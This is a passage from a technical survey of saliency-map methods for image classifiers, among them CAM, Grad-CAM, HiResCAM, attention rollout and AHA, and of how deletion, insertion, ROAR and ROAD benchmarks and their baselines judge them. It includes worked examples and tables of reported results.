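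More recent methods optimise the map for these benchmarks directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, AHA, to produce a map for any image in a single pass. The benchmarks depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, and sorting has no useful gradient, so the paper replaces sorting with a soft version in which a region can belong partly to the top 10% and partly to the next. During training, AHA ranks the regions of a grid, and the program removes or restores them in that order and uses the resulting changes in the classifier's score to update AHA. AHA can also be trained for a few more steps on the image to be explained.

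The table shows results for the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, averaged over black, grey and blurred baselines. TIS is the method in the comparison most similar to RISE, because it scores the image with subsets of patches removed. MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
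| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.55 |

The most striking result is AHA's speed, although it needs retraining for every new classifier. The differences in quality are less clear. MDA optimises the benchmark for each image and still does worse than TIS on both deletion and insertion. Without extra steps, AHA does better than TIS on deletion but not on insertion. With the extra steps it does better on both, but they optimise these same measures on the test image itself. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, TIS keeps a tiny lead on insertion (0.609 against 0.608). Schinagl and colleagues report that further benchmarks confirm AHA's advantage, and acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

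They also present AHA's sharp outlines as an advantage, noting that its maps follow object boundaries where other methods give blocks. Some of this sharpness may come from DINOv3, the large, fixed vision network whose features AHA uses to build its maps. Those features can help AHA trace an object whatever the classifier responds to. Image generators cause a similar problem in activation maximisation. One way to check would be to train AHA on a classifier known to rely on the background and see whether the maps highlight the background instead of the object.

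## Averaging activation channels: CAM, Grad-CAM and attention maps

RISE and extremal perturbations run the network thousands of times for each image. Class activation mapping (CAM) needs only one run, because it builds its map from activations the network already computes. For networks of a certain design, the map breaks the class score down exactly. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks by averaging gradients, but loses this exactness. Attention rollout, its usual counterpart for transformers, averages over attention heads.

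### Why CAM adds up to the class score

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Let Aₖ(p) be the activation of channel k at position p, N the number of positions, and wₖ the weight of channel k for the class. The score is

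s = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

Adding up the same terms position by position gives

s = (1/N) Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

M is the class activation map, and its average over positions is the class score. Suppose a layer has a left and a right position and two channels, with (left, right) activations of (4, 0) and (2, 2). If the class weights are 1 and −0.5, the map is 4 − 1 = 3 on the left and 0 − 1 = −1 on the right. Its average is 1, the same score the network gets by averaging each channel before applying the weights (2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1). Many networks also add a constant to each score, and this constant isn't tied to any position. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0 and found little or no effect on accuracy.

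The averaging does no harm here because the network itself averages. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling also encourages the network to learn to respond to a whole object, because every inactive position lowers the average. With max pooling, one strong detection is enough.

However, the map explains the class's score and not its probability, which also depends on the other classes. Suppose we add 1 to the second channel's weight for every class. All the scores rise by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but the map in the example changes from (3, −1) to (5, 1), and the right-hand position now seems to support the class. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes this ambiguity. The resulting map explains why the network favors husky over Shih Tzu, for example, rather than why it gives husky a high score.

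The breakdown is also exact only for positions in the last layer. Each of these can depend on a large part of the image.

### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging gradients

Grad-CAM replaces the class weight wₖ with the average gradient of the score over the channel:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂s/∂Aₖ(p)

map(p) = relu(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p))

Grad-CAM works for any network with convolutional layers. If the network ends in global average pooling and a single dense layer, the gradient for channel k is wₖ/N at every position, so averaging it over positions loses no information. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that for these networks Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as CAM. They list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples.

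Grad-CAM can be unfaithful when the later layers treat positions differently. VGG16, for example, feeds the whole grid into a dense layer with a separate weight for each position. Suppose one channel has activation 1 at two positions, and the gradients there are +3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM scores both positions 1, although the second one lowers the class score. If the activation at the second position rises to 2, Grad-CAM scores the positions 1 and 2, ranking the harmful one above the helpful one. With gradients of +3 and −3, the channel's weight is 0, so it contributes nothing to the map.

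Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

map(p) = Σₖ Aₖ(p) · ∂s/∂Aₖ(p)

In the first example this gives (3, −1), or (3, 0) after the usual display step sets negative values to zero. If a single dense layer follows the last convolutional layer, the score is exactly the sum of these products plus a constant. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several dense layers, or to earlier convolutional layers. In those cases the product can miss a saturated activation, just as a raw gradient can.

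### Whether a coarse map can still be useful

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer without pooling. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used was always 0, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and network. The 0 follows from the proof, but the experiment shows that the two maps differ in practice.

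Grad-CAM nevertheless did slightly better at outlining objects. For the ResNet, its overlap with the true outline averaged 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. For the DenseNet, the averages were 29.4% for Grad-CAM and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare the maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

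This is a good reason to use Grad-CAM for finding objects, but it doesn't make Grad-CAM a better explanation. A classifier may need only a distinctive part of a sofa, and a map that spreads over the rest will match the outline better but misrepresent what the classifier used. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for a lung finding, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map there might reject a network that was using the right region.

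HiResCAM's theoretical advantage doesn't always hold for other networks, though. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored better than HiResCAM on a transformer classifier, for which HiResCAM has no guarantee.

### Highlighting a region the network cannot see

A map is easier to test if part of the image has no effect on the network. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network whose output does not depend on part of the image, and measured how much of each map fell on that part.

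They first analysed a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one dense layer. They drew the weights at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ², then set every dense weight connected to the lower half of the grid to zero. If V is the number of filters, h × w the size of the grid before pooling and h′ × w′ its size afterwards, they prove that for V above 20

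E[Grad-CAM(p)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

where m is the patch of the image that position p receives. The expected score is therefore positive wherever the patch is not completely black, even in the lower half.

The positive value comes from the last step of Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero. The expected map before this step is 0 everywhere because the random channel weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. For example, values of +1 and −1 average to 0, but the step turns them into +1 and 0, which average to ½. The bound is the same in both halves, so the theorem shows that Grad-CAM can't distinguish the seen half from the unseen half in an untrained network, but doesn't show that it favours the unseen half.

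To find out whether training fixes this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG16 on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, and they fixed all the dense weights connected to the bottom nine rows at zero. Cells in the top five rows still receive information from further down the image, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) can't affect the output. The network classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the unrestricted network, so it remained a realistic classifier.

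STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN are datasets of 100 images each. Every image shows two animals of the same class, one of them in the unseen strip. STACK-MIX joins the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. STACK-GEN uses pictures from an image generator of one animal stacked on top of another, cropped to fit. The test is demanding because a channel that detects the animal will be active in both places, while the network uses only one of them.

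The score is the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the map's values in the unseen strip, as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. A faithful map scores 0, and a completely flat map would score about 49.

| Method | How it weights a channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, with more weight on active positions | 23.8 | 22.8 |
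| Grad-CAM++ | average of positive gradients, rescaled using higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | class score after masking the image with the channel | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | relative drop in the class score after setting the channel to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | weights that maximise the class score of the image masked by the map | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

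Another variant, EigenCAM, scored 51.7 and 55.8, slightly worse than a flat map. Because the score uses squares, it can seem worse than it is. For example, in a map that scores 22.7, the unseen strip holds about 5% of the total squared intensity.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure how the network responds to each channel instead of using gradients, yet they do only slightly better than Grad-CAM. The main problem therefore seems to be that each channel gets a single weight for all positions, however that weight is chosen. Opti-CAM optimises its weights and still does worse than Grad-CAM. Unlike Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks, it has no penalty on the highlighted area. Since the unseen strip can't affect the score either, Opti-CAM's optimisation doesn't favour leaving the strip dark.

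The result applies most directly to networks like VGG16. A network with global average pooling uses the same weights at every position, so it can't ignore part of the grid in this way, and Grad-CAM at its last layer is the same as CAM.

### From a coarse grid to pixels

HiResCAM's perfect score does not measure an error in the opposite direction. Its map was blank for the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the output. The 82 pixel rows in between can influence the output because convolutions carry information from them into cells higher up the grid. HiResCAM correctly gives the lower cells no credit. The error comes from stretching the grid over the photograph and treating each cell as if it represented the pixels underneath.

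All the maps in this family share this step, called upsampling. A 7 × 7 grid over a 224 × 224 image has one value for each 32 × 32 block of pixels. Interpolating between these values gives a smooth map, but the gradual changes between them don't measure anything about the pixels there. If neighbouring cells have the values 0 and 1, a pixel halfway between them gets 0.5 whatever it contains. The receptive fields also overlap heavily, so neighbouring cells depend on many of the same pixels.

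A finer grid helps to some extent. Zhou and colleagues removed several of GoogLeNet's last layers to refine the grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. Localization error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They also added a new convolutional layer and retrained the network, so the grid may not account for the whole improvement.

Another way to get a finer grid is to apply Grad-CAM or HiResCAM to an earlier layer. But more of the network then lies between the map and the score, and the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the activations. The map is therefore more detailed, but its meaning is approximate instead of exact. At the input, HiResCAM becomes the gradient times the pixel values, which Draelos and Carin consider too noisy to distinguish between classes.

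### Averaging attention heads and layers

A vision transformer such as ViT usually classifies an image from one extra token, called CLS, instead of pooling a final grid. CLS collects information from the patches over many layers. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Attention rollout combines the weights from all heads and layers into one map.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start by averaging the attention matrices of the heads in each layer. Row i of the averaged matrix A shows how much token i draws on every token. A transformer also adds each token's old vector to the result of the attention step, which the method represents by mixing in the identity matrix I. It then multiplies the layers together:

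Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

The CLS row of R is the heatmap. Suppose a network has two layers, a CLS token and two patches. In the first layer, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while the other tokens attend to themselves. In the second layer, CLS attends only to patch 1. The last layer's attention alone gives patch 1 all the credit. Rollout gives CLS ½ and each patch ¼, because half of what patch 1 passes on came from patch 2.

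Rollout is more sensible than looking at one layer, but it relies on strong assumptions. By convention, it gives equal weight to the old vector and to what attention adds, although the old vector may be much larger. It also ignores the other computations in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's output as a summary of how attention spreads information, not as the exact evolution of hidden states.

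Averaging the attention heads ignores how much each one contributes. If one head attends to a dog and another to the grass, both get equal weight, even if later layers ignore the grass. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads instead. Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that counts against the class can look as important as one that supports it. As *AtMan* (2023) points out, attention rollout doesn't use the network's output, so an image gets the same map for every class.

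The original evidence for rollout comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank token, measured the effect on the predicted probability, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the attention scores. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with raw attention. But raw attention from the first layer alone reached 0.69, so combining the layers was only slightly better than choosing the best one. On a sentiment classifier, every correlation between these methods and input gradients was below 0.15. Abnar and Zuidema recommend caution because rollout makes simplifying assumptions.

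### Architecture-specific maps against a black-box control

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested rollout and Grad-CAM on networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. The images are 64 × 64 maps of working and failed chips and fall into nine classes. They used Grad-CAM for a ResNet18 with added attention modules, a DenseNet121, and Swin-Tiny (a transformer that keeps a grid of activations), and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny. As a control, they applied RISE to all four networks, because it needs only their outputs.

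They then ran the deletion benchmark on every map, setting the removed pixels to zero. The table gives the results (lower is better) for one trained copy of each network on 198 images.

| Network and map | Own map | Random order | RISE | Own map, with blur instead of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
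| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

With zeros, the Grad-CAM maps were little or no better than a random order, rollout was much better, and RISE was better still. The rankings of the architecture-specific maps were stable when Jia and colleagues retrained the networks. Rollout averaged 0.211 over three training runs, and the Grad-CAM maps averaged between 0.432 and 0.525.

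Jia and colleagues conclude that a map tends to be more faithful if it uses the operations that produce the network's decision, as rollout uses attention. RISE's low scores on all four networks support their view that the gap comes from the explanation method, not the networks. But their conclusion doesn't easily explain the ResNet result. A standard ResNet18 ends in global average pooling and one dense layer. If theirs does too, Grad-CAM at the last layer breaks the class score down exactly, so it reflects the network's decision more directly than rollout can.

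The size of the grid seems a likelier explanation. Swin-Tiny's final grid for these images is only 2 × 2, and a standard ResNet18 or DenseNet121 shrinks its input by the same factor. A map on a grid that small can do little more than rank four quadrants. ViT-Tiny, by contrast, has a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In a ResNet18, each of the four cells can depend on the whole wafer, so even an exact breakdown over cells gives almost no information about pixels. This would fit Jia and colleagues' observation that the ResNet's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left for every class of wafer.

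Jia and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of the grid by applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny's last layer, which scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. This result may have more to do with the choice of layer. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so the gradients for all the patches are exactly zero at the output of the last layer, and the Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny is blank in the example they show. Their comparison with the last layer's attention alone is more informative. It scored 0.367, so combining the layers helped considerably here.

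Part of RISE's advantage may come from the test, because both hide pixels by setting them to zero. Zero is a more natural choice than blurring for wafers, where it stands for the background, but the ranking of the other maps depends on this choice. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, rollout went from best to nearly worst and the ResNet's Grad-CAM came first. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise.

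The results also changed on a second dataset, MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained copy of each network and tested the maps on 200 photographs of defective objects. For the ResNet, removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave a score of 0.413, and removing them in RISE's order gave 0.886. Grad-CAM also did better than RISE on DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny, but rollout did worse than RISE on ViT-Tiny (0.770 against 0.656).

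Jia and colleagues suggest that pretraining gave these networks more varied internal features. Alternatively, a patch of black pixels may look like a defect. The network would then keep classifying the image as defective however many pixels the test removed, and the masked images that RISE relies on would all get similar scores, which is when its maps degenerate. On the insertion benchmark, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on the ResNet (0.905 against 0.846, where higher is better) and on Swin-Tiny, but worse than rollout on ViT-Tiny. For three of the four networks, which map scored better depended on whether the test removed or restored pixels.

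## Benchmarks that remove pixels and measure the change

Deletion and insertion scores have determined the outcome of many comparisons between RISE, Grad-CAM and attention rollout. But each removed pixel must be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which map scores best.

### Both scores on a four-pixel image

The deletion and insertion scores use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. For deletion, a program replaces the pixels with a baseline, highest-ranked first, and records the class score after each step. The deletion score is the average of these class scores. Lower is better, because the class score should drop sharply in the early steps if the map ranks the most important pixels highest. For insertion, the program starts from the baseline image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Higher is better, because the class score should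 then rise early.

Suppose a network computes the class score x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄. For the image (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0), where 0 is black, the score is 2.4. The gradient is (1, 2, 3, 4), which ranks the fourth pixel highest. Gradient times input is (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0), which ranks the first pixel highest. The table uses black as the baseline.

| Map | Class scores during deletion | Deletion score | Class scores during insertion | Insertion score |
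|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Gradient | 2.4, 1.8, 1, 0 | 1.3 | 0, 0.6, 1.4, 2.4 | 1.1 |

The gradient does worse because it starts with a pixel that is already black, so removing it changes nothing.

In this linear model, the class scores after deleting a set of pixels and after inserting the same set always add up to 2.4, so a map that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other. The sum isn't fixed in deep networks, which is how RISE could beat Grad-CAM on insertion and lose to it on deletion for the same network.

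Of an older pair of tests, one removes the most relevant pixels first and the other removes the least relevant first. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, note that these tests can be converted into deletion and insertion. Removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. They also point out the problem that averaging over a dataset gives confident classifications more influence, because their probabilities have more room to fall. A photograph that starts at 0.9, for example, can drop further than one that starts at 0.4.

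### Why the class score falls

Replacing half of a photograph's pixels with grey adds edges and shapes and can make the image out of distribution. The class score may fall because the network has lost evidence it relied on, or because the altered image is unlike its training images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to tell the classes apart was evidently still there, so most of the original fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

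A bad map can get a good deletion score. Hooker and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs were informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first inputs removed were useless. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

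### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the modified images. If the map is good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. They repeated the training five times for each setting on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101.

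The controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how close they are to an edge. Neither uses the trained network. The table gives the accuracy after retraining. With intact images, the networks reached 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 50% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
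| Random | 51.10 | 38.12 | 75.80 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 56.30 | 44.33 | 78.91 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 58.29 | 56.08 | 83.09 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.12 | 60.30 | 83.78 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.33 | 65.02 | 83.97 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 32.98 | 12.40 | 64.83 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 33.24 | 9.23 | 67.40 | 15.69 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and plain SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad also did worse than the single gradient it averages, although it needed 15 times as many gradient computations. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. On ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 63.53% for a random ranking, 66.75% for gradients, 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad.

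The sign of the gradient probably accounts for much of plain SmoothGrad's poor result. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed values, so the pixels with the most negative gradients came last. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the others. On Birdsnap, keeping the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest gave an accuracy of 64.64%. Keeping the lowest-ranked 10% gave 65.02%, while a random 10% gave about 38%.

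Each end of SmoothGrad's ranking therefore retained almost everything a new network needed. We would expect this if strong positive and strong negative gradients both fall on the bird. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single gradient or integrated-gradients map, so that pixels are ranked by size regardless of sign, made it slightly better than random. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) deals with the sign's ambiguity by ranking pixels twice, once by absolute value and once by positive values only. Its insertion and deletion tests use a blurred baseline.

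Sign doesn't explain the whole gap, since squaring alone gave only small gains. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. They left the reason for future work. In the reverse test on Birdsnap, keeping the top 10% of pixels gave 55.32% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 55.03% for VarGrad, both below plain SmoothGrad's 64.64%. Hooker and colleagues consider this test less informative because the methods score closer together, but it reverses plain SmoothGrad's ranking against the other two.

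### What the retrained network measures

Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it also produces a different network. Suppose the original network recognises a species by its beak and ignores its wings, and a faithful map highlights the beak. Once the beaks are removed, the new network can learn to use the wings, so its accuracy barely falls and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that such redundant evidence can delay the fall in accuracy, which is one reason they test removing several different fractions of the pixels. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

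*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing no information about the network. In a simplified version of its example, two pixels are independent coin tosses, and the correct label is the first pixel. Network A relies on the first pixel, and network B, which is badly trained, relies on the second. With an accurate map, ROAR removes the first pixel for A, so a retrained network can only guess and scores 50%. It removes the second pixel for B, so a retrained network scores 100%. The average is 75%. A map that highlights the first pixel for every network averages 50%, which is a better ROAR score because lower accuracy after retraining counts as better.

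Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real networks by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. They used ResNets and three datasets, one each of small photographs, house numbers and birds. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about the network to the map. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

This isn't conclusive on its own, because blurring a map may give a better idea of which region matters without adding information, just as averaging ten noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. The random controls are stronger evidence. On the bird dataset CUB-200, accuracy was 62.0% after removing a random 90% of the pixels, but 5.3% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. When 50% was removed, the accuracies were 71.0% and 28.2%. Neither control contains any information about the network,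 so the shape of the removed area can greatly change the score.

Song and colleagues' result casts doubt on ROAR's most famous finding, that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat a random ranking. The random ranking removes scattered pixels, so it was an easy control to beat if the two methods tend to remove whole regions. The low accuracies they produce may still mean that they locate the evidence the network uses, but a fairer control would remove random regions of similar size and shape.

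### When the removed area gives away the class

The new network can also use the shape of the removed area to classify images. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over the left side of some images and the right side of others. The new network can then infer the object's position from the position of the paint, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

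They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after the gaps are filled. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the benchmark should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third is the class information that the shape adds when the filled image is already known. If the removed pixels can be identified by their colour, the filled image reveals the whole mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

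To make the gaps hard to find, Rong and colleagues' benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In a single row of pixels with values 2, gap, gap, 8, the gaps become about 4 and 6. They report that results with this filling depend much less on whether the test removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also found that skipping retraining didn't change the results significantly and saved up to 99% of the computation.

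ROAD skips retraining and scores the original network, so the objection about the beak and the wings no longer applies. But the filled images can still be unfamiliar to the network, and filling creates a new bias. If a removed pixel has intact neighbours on every side, their average will usually be close to its original value, so removing scattered pixels from a smooth area changes very little. Removing a solid region destroys all the detail inside it. This may be why ROAD also favours blurred maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR score.

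### A different winner for each baseline

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of baseline affects the ordinary deletion and insertion scores. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 baselines. The baselines included black, the average colour of the dataset or the photograph, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and images with part of their frequency content scrambled. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly between baselines, and it was just as unreliable for a vision transformer.

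The same reversal can occur for a single image. For a photograph of a flamingo, Brunke and colleagues found that switching between a blurred and a constant-colour baseline changed whether RISE or Grad-CAM scored better. They also ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, and the three maps agreed closely for only 389 photographs. A RISE score from a single run may therefore depend on which random masks it used.

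Picard and colleagues show that baselines can favour different methods even when the network is linear. Replacing a pixel with black removes its whole contribution to the score, which is its weight times its value, so the best order removes the pixels with the largest contributions first. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients from black all rank pixels by this contribution. RISE gives each pixel half its contribution plus a constant shared by all pixels, so it produces the same ranking.

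Now suppose we "remove" a pixel by adding random noise to it. The score changes by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's original value, so the best order depends only on the weights. A plain gradient map shows these weights, and so does SmoothGrad, because it averages identical gradients. Picard and colleagues conclude that these two methods are optimal for noise drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

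Their proof has the direction wrong for that noise, which brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average. This raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weights gives the lowest deletion score. The conclusion does hold, however, for noise between −1 and 0, which darkens each pixel by 0.5 on average. In the four-pixel example, the gradient's order then gives average class scores of 0.4, −1.1, −2.1 and −2.6, for a deletion score of −1.35, while gradient times input gets −0.1. With a black baseline, gradient times input had the better score, 0.5 against the gradient's 1.3, so the ranking has reversed although the network, the image and both maps are the same.

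Both baselines are valid. The black baseline tests which pixels contribute to the score compared with a black image, and the noise baseline tests which pixels the score is sensitive to. The attribution methods differ in the same way, so each does best on the benchmark that matches its definition of importance.

### Why a stable insertion ranking may not help

Picard and colleagues argue against trusting the insertion ranking for the ResNet50, even though it changed much less between baselines. For each altered image, they measured the distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space, and treated a large distance as a sign that the image was out of distribution. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from such images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

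Insertion begins with an image that contains only the baseline. In their account, it gives the highest scores to maps that get the network out of this unfamiliar state in the fewest steps, which may have little to do with how the network classifies an intact photograph. The insertion ranking was also less stable for the vision transformer. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, also gave rankings that depended on the baseline.

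The finding doesn't make deletion trustworthy. A deletion curve is highest at the start, when the image is nearly intact, so most of the area under it will come from familiar images. The score still depends on how soon the curve falls, and it can fall early because the first removed patches look unfamiliar to the network.

### A baseline made for one network

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information while keeping the image in distribution. None of the usual baselines did both, and the more information a baseline removed, the further out of distribution the images moved. Some of the supposedly empty images led the ResNet50 to predict a class with high confidence.

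Filling the gaps with an image generator can restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter scene. If the test removes the dog, the generator fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

They therefore generate a baseline with feature visualisation. Using MACO, which keeps the frequency content of an average photograph, they look for an image that makes the activations h in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

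x* = argmin ‖h(x)‖²

If the activations reach zero, the class scores contain only the last layer's bias terms, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The resulting baseline depends on the network but not on the photograph. Picard and colleagues report that it balances removing information and staying in distribution better than the other baselines did.

It's a sensible definition of "nothing there" for the network. But information removal is measured by how small the class scores become, and the optimiser minimises nearly the same quantity, so good results on that measure are partly guaranteed by the method. A neutral image might also stop being neutral when a patch of it is placed beside part of an object, such as half a dog. And a better compromise doesn't show that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct.

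### Recent scores with and without averaging

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report scores for an averaged map and a similar map without the average. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) provides the table's scores for ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides those for ResNet50 on ImageNet, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) provides those for flowers. In each pair, the table lists the score without the extra average first.

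| Network | Without the extra average | With it | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | gradient times input | integrated gradients | 0.199, 0.140 | 0.438, 0.519 |
| VGG16 | gradient times input | integrated gradients | 0.111, 0.080 | 0.517, 0.606 |
| InceptionV3 | gradient times input | integrated gradients | 0.169, 0.131 | 0.394, 0.475 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | gradient times input | integrated gradients | 0.101, 0.078 | 0.373, 0.368 |
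| ResNet50, ImageNet | integrated gradients (one starting image) | expected gradients (many) | 0.078, 0.090 | 0.368, 0.352 |
| ResNet-50, flowers | Grad-CAM++ | Smooth Grad-CAM++ (noisy copies) | 0.248, 0.265 | 0.539, 0.539 |

Scores are comparable within a row but not between papers, because papers remove pixels differently. Guo and colleagues, for instance, remove 3,136 pixels at a time, a sixteenth of a 224 × 224 image.

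Averaging along a path improved the deletion score for all four networks and the insertion score for three of them. When the path starts from a black image, gradient times input equals integrated gradients computed only at the path's endpoint, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of averaging. If the method and the benchmark used the same baseline, that may explain part of the gain.

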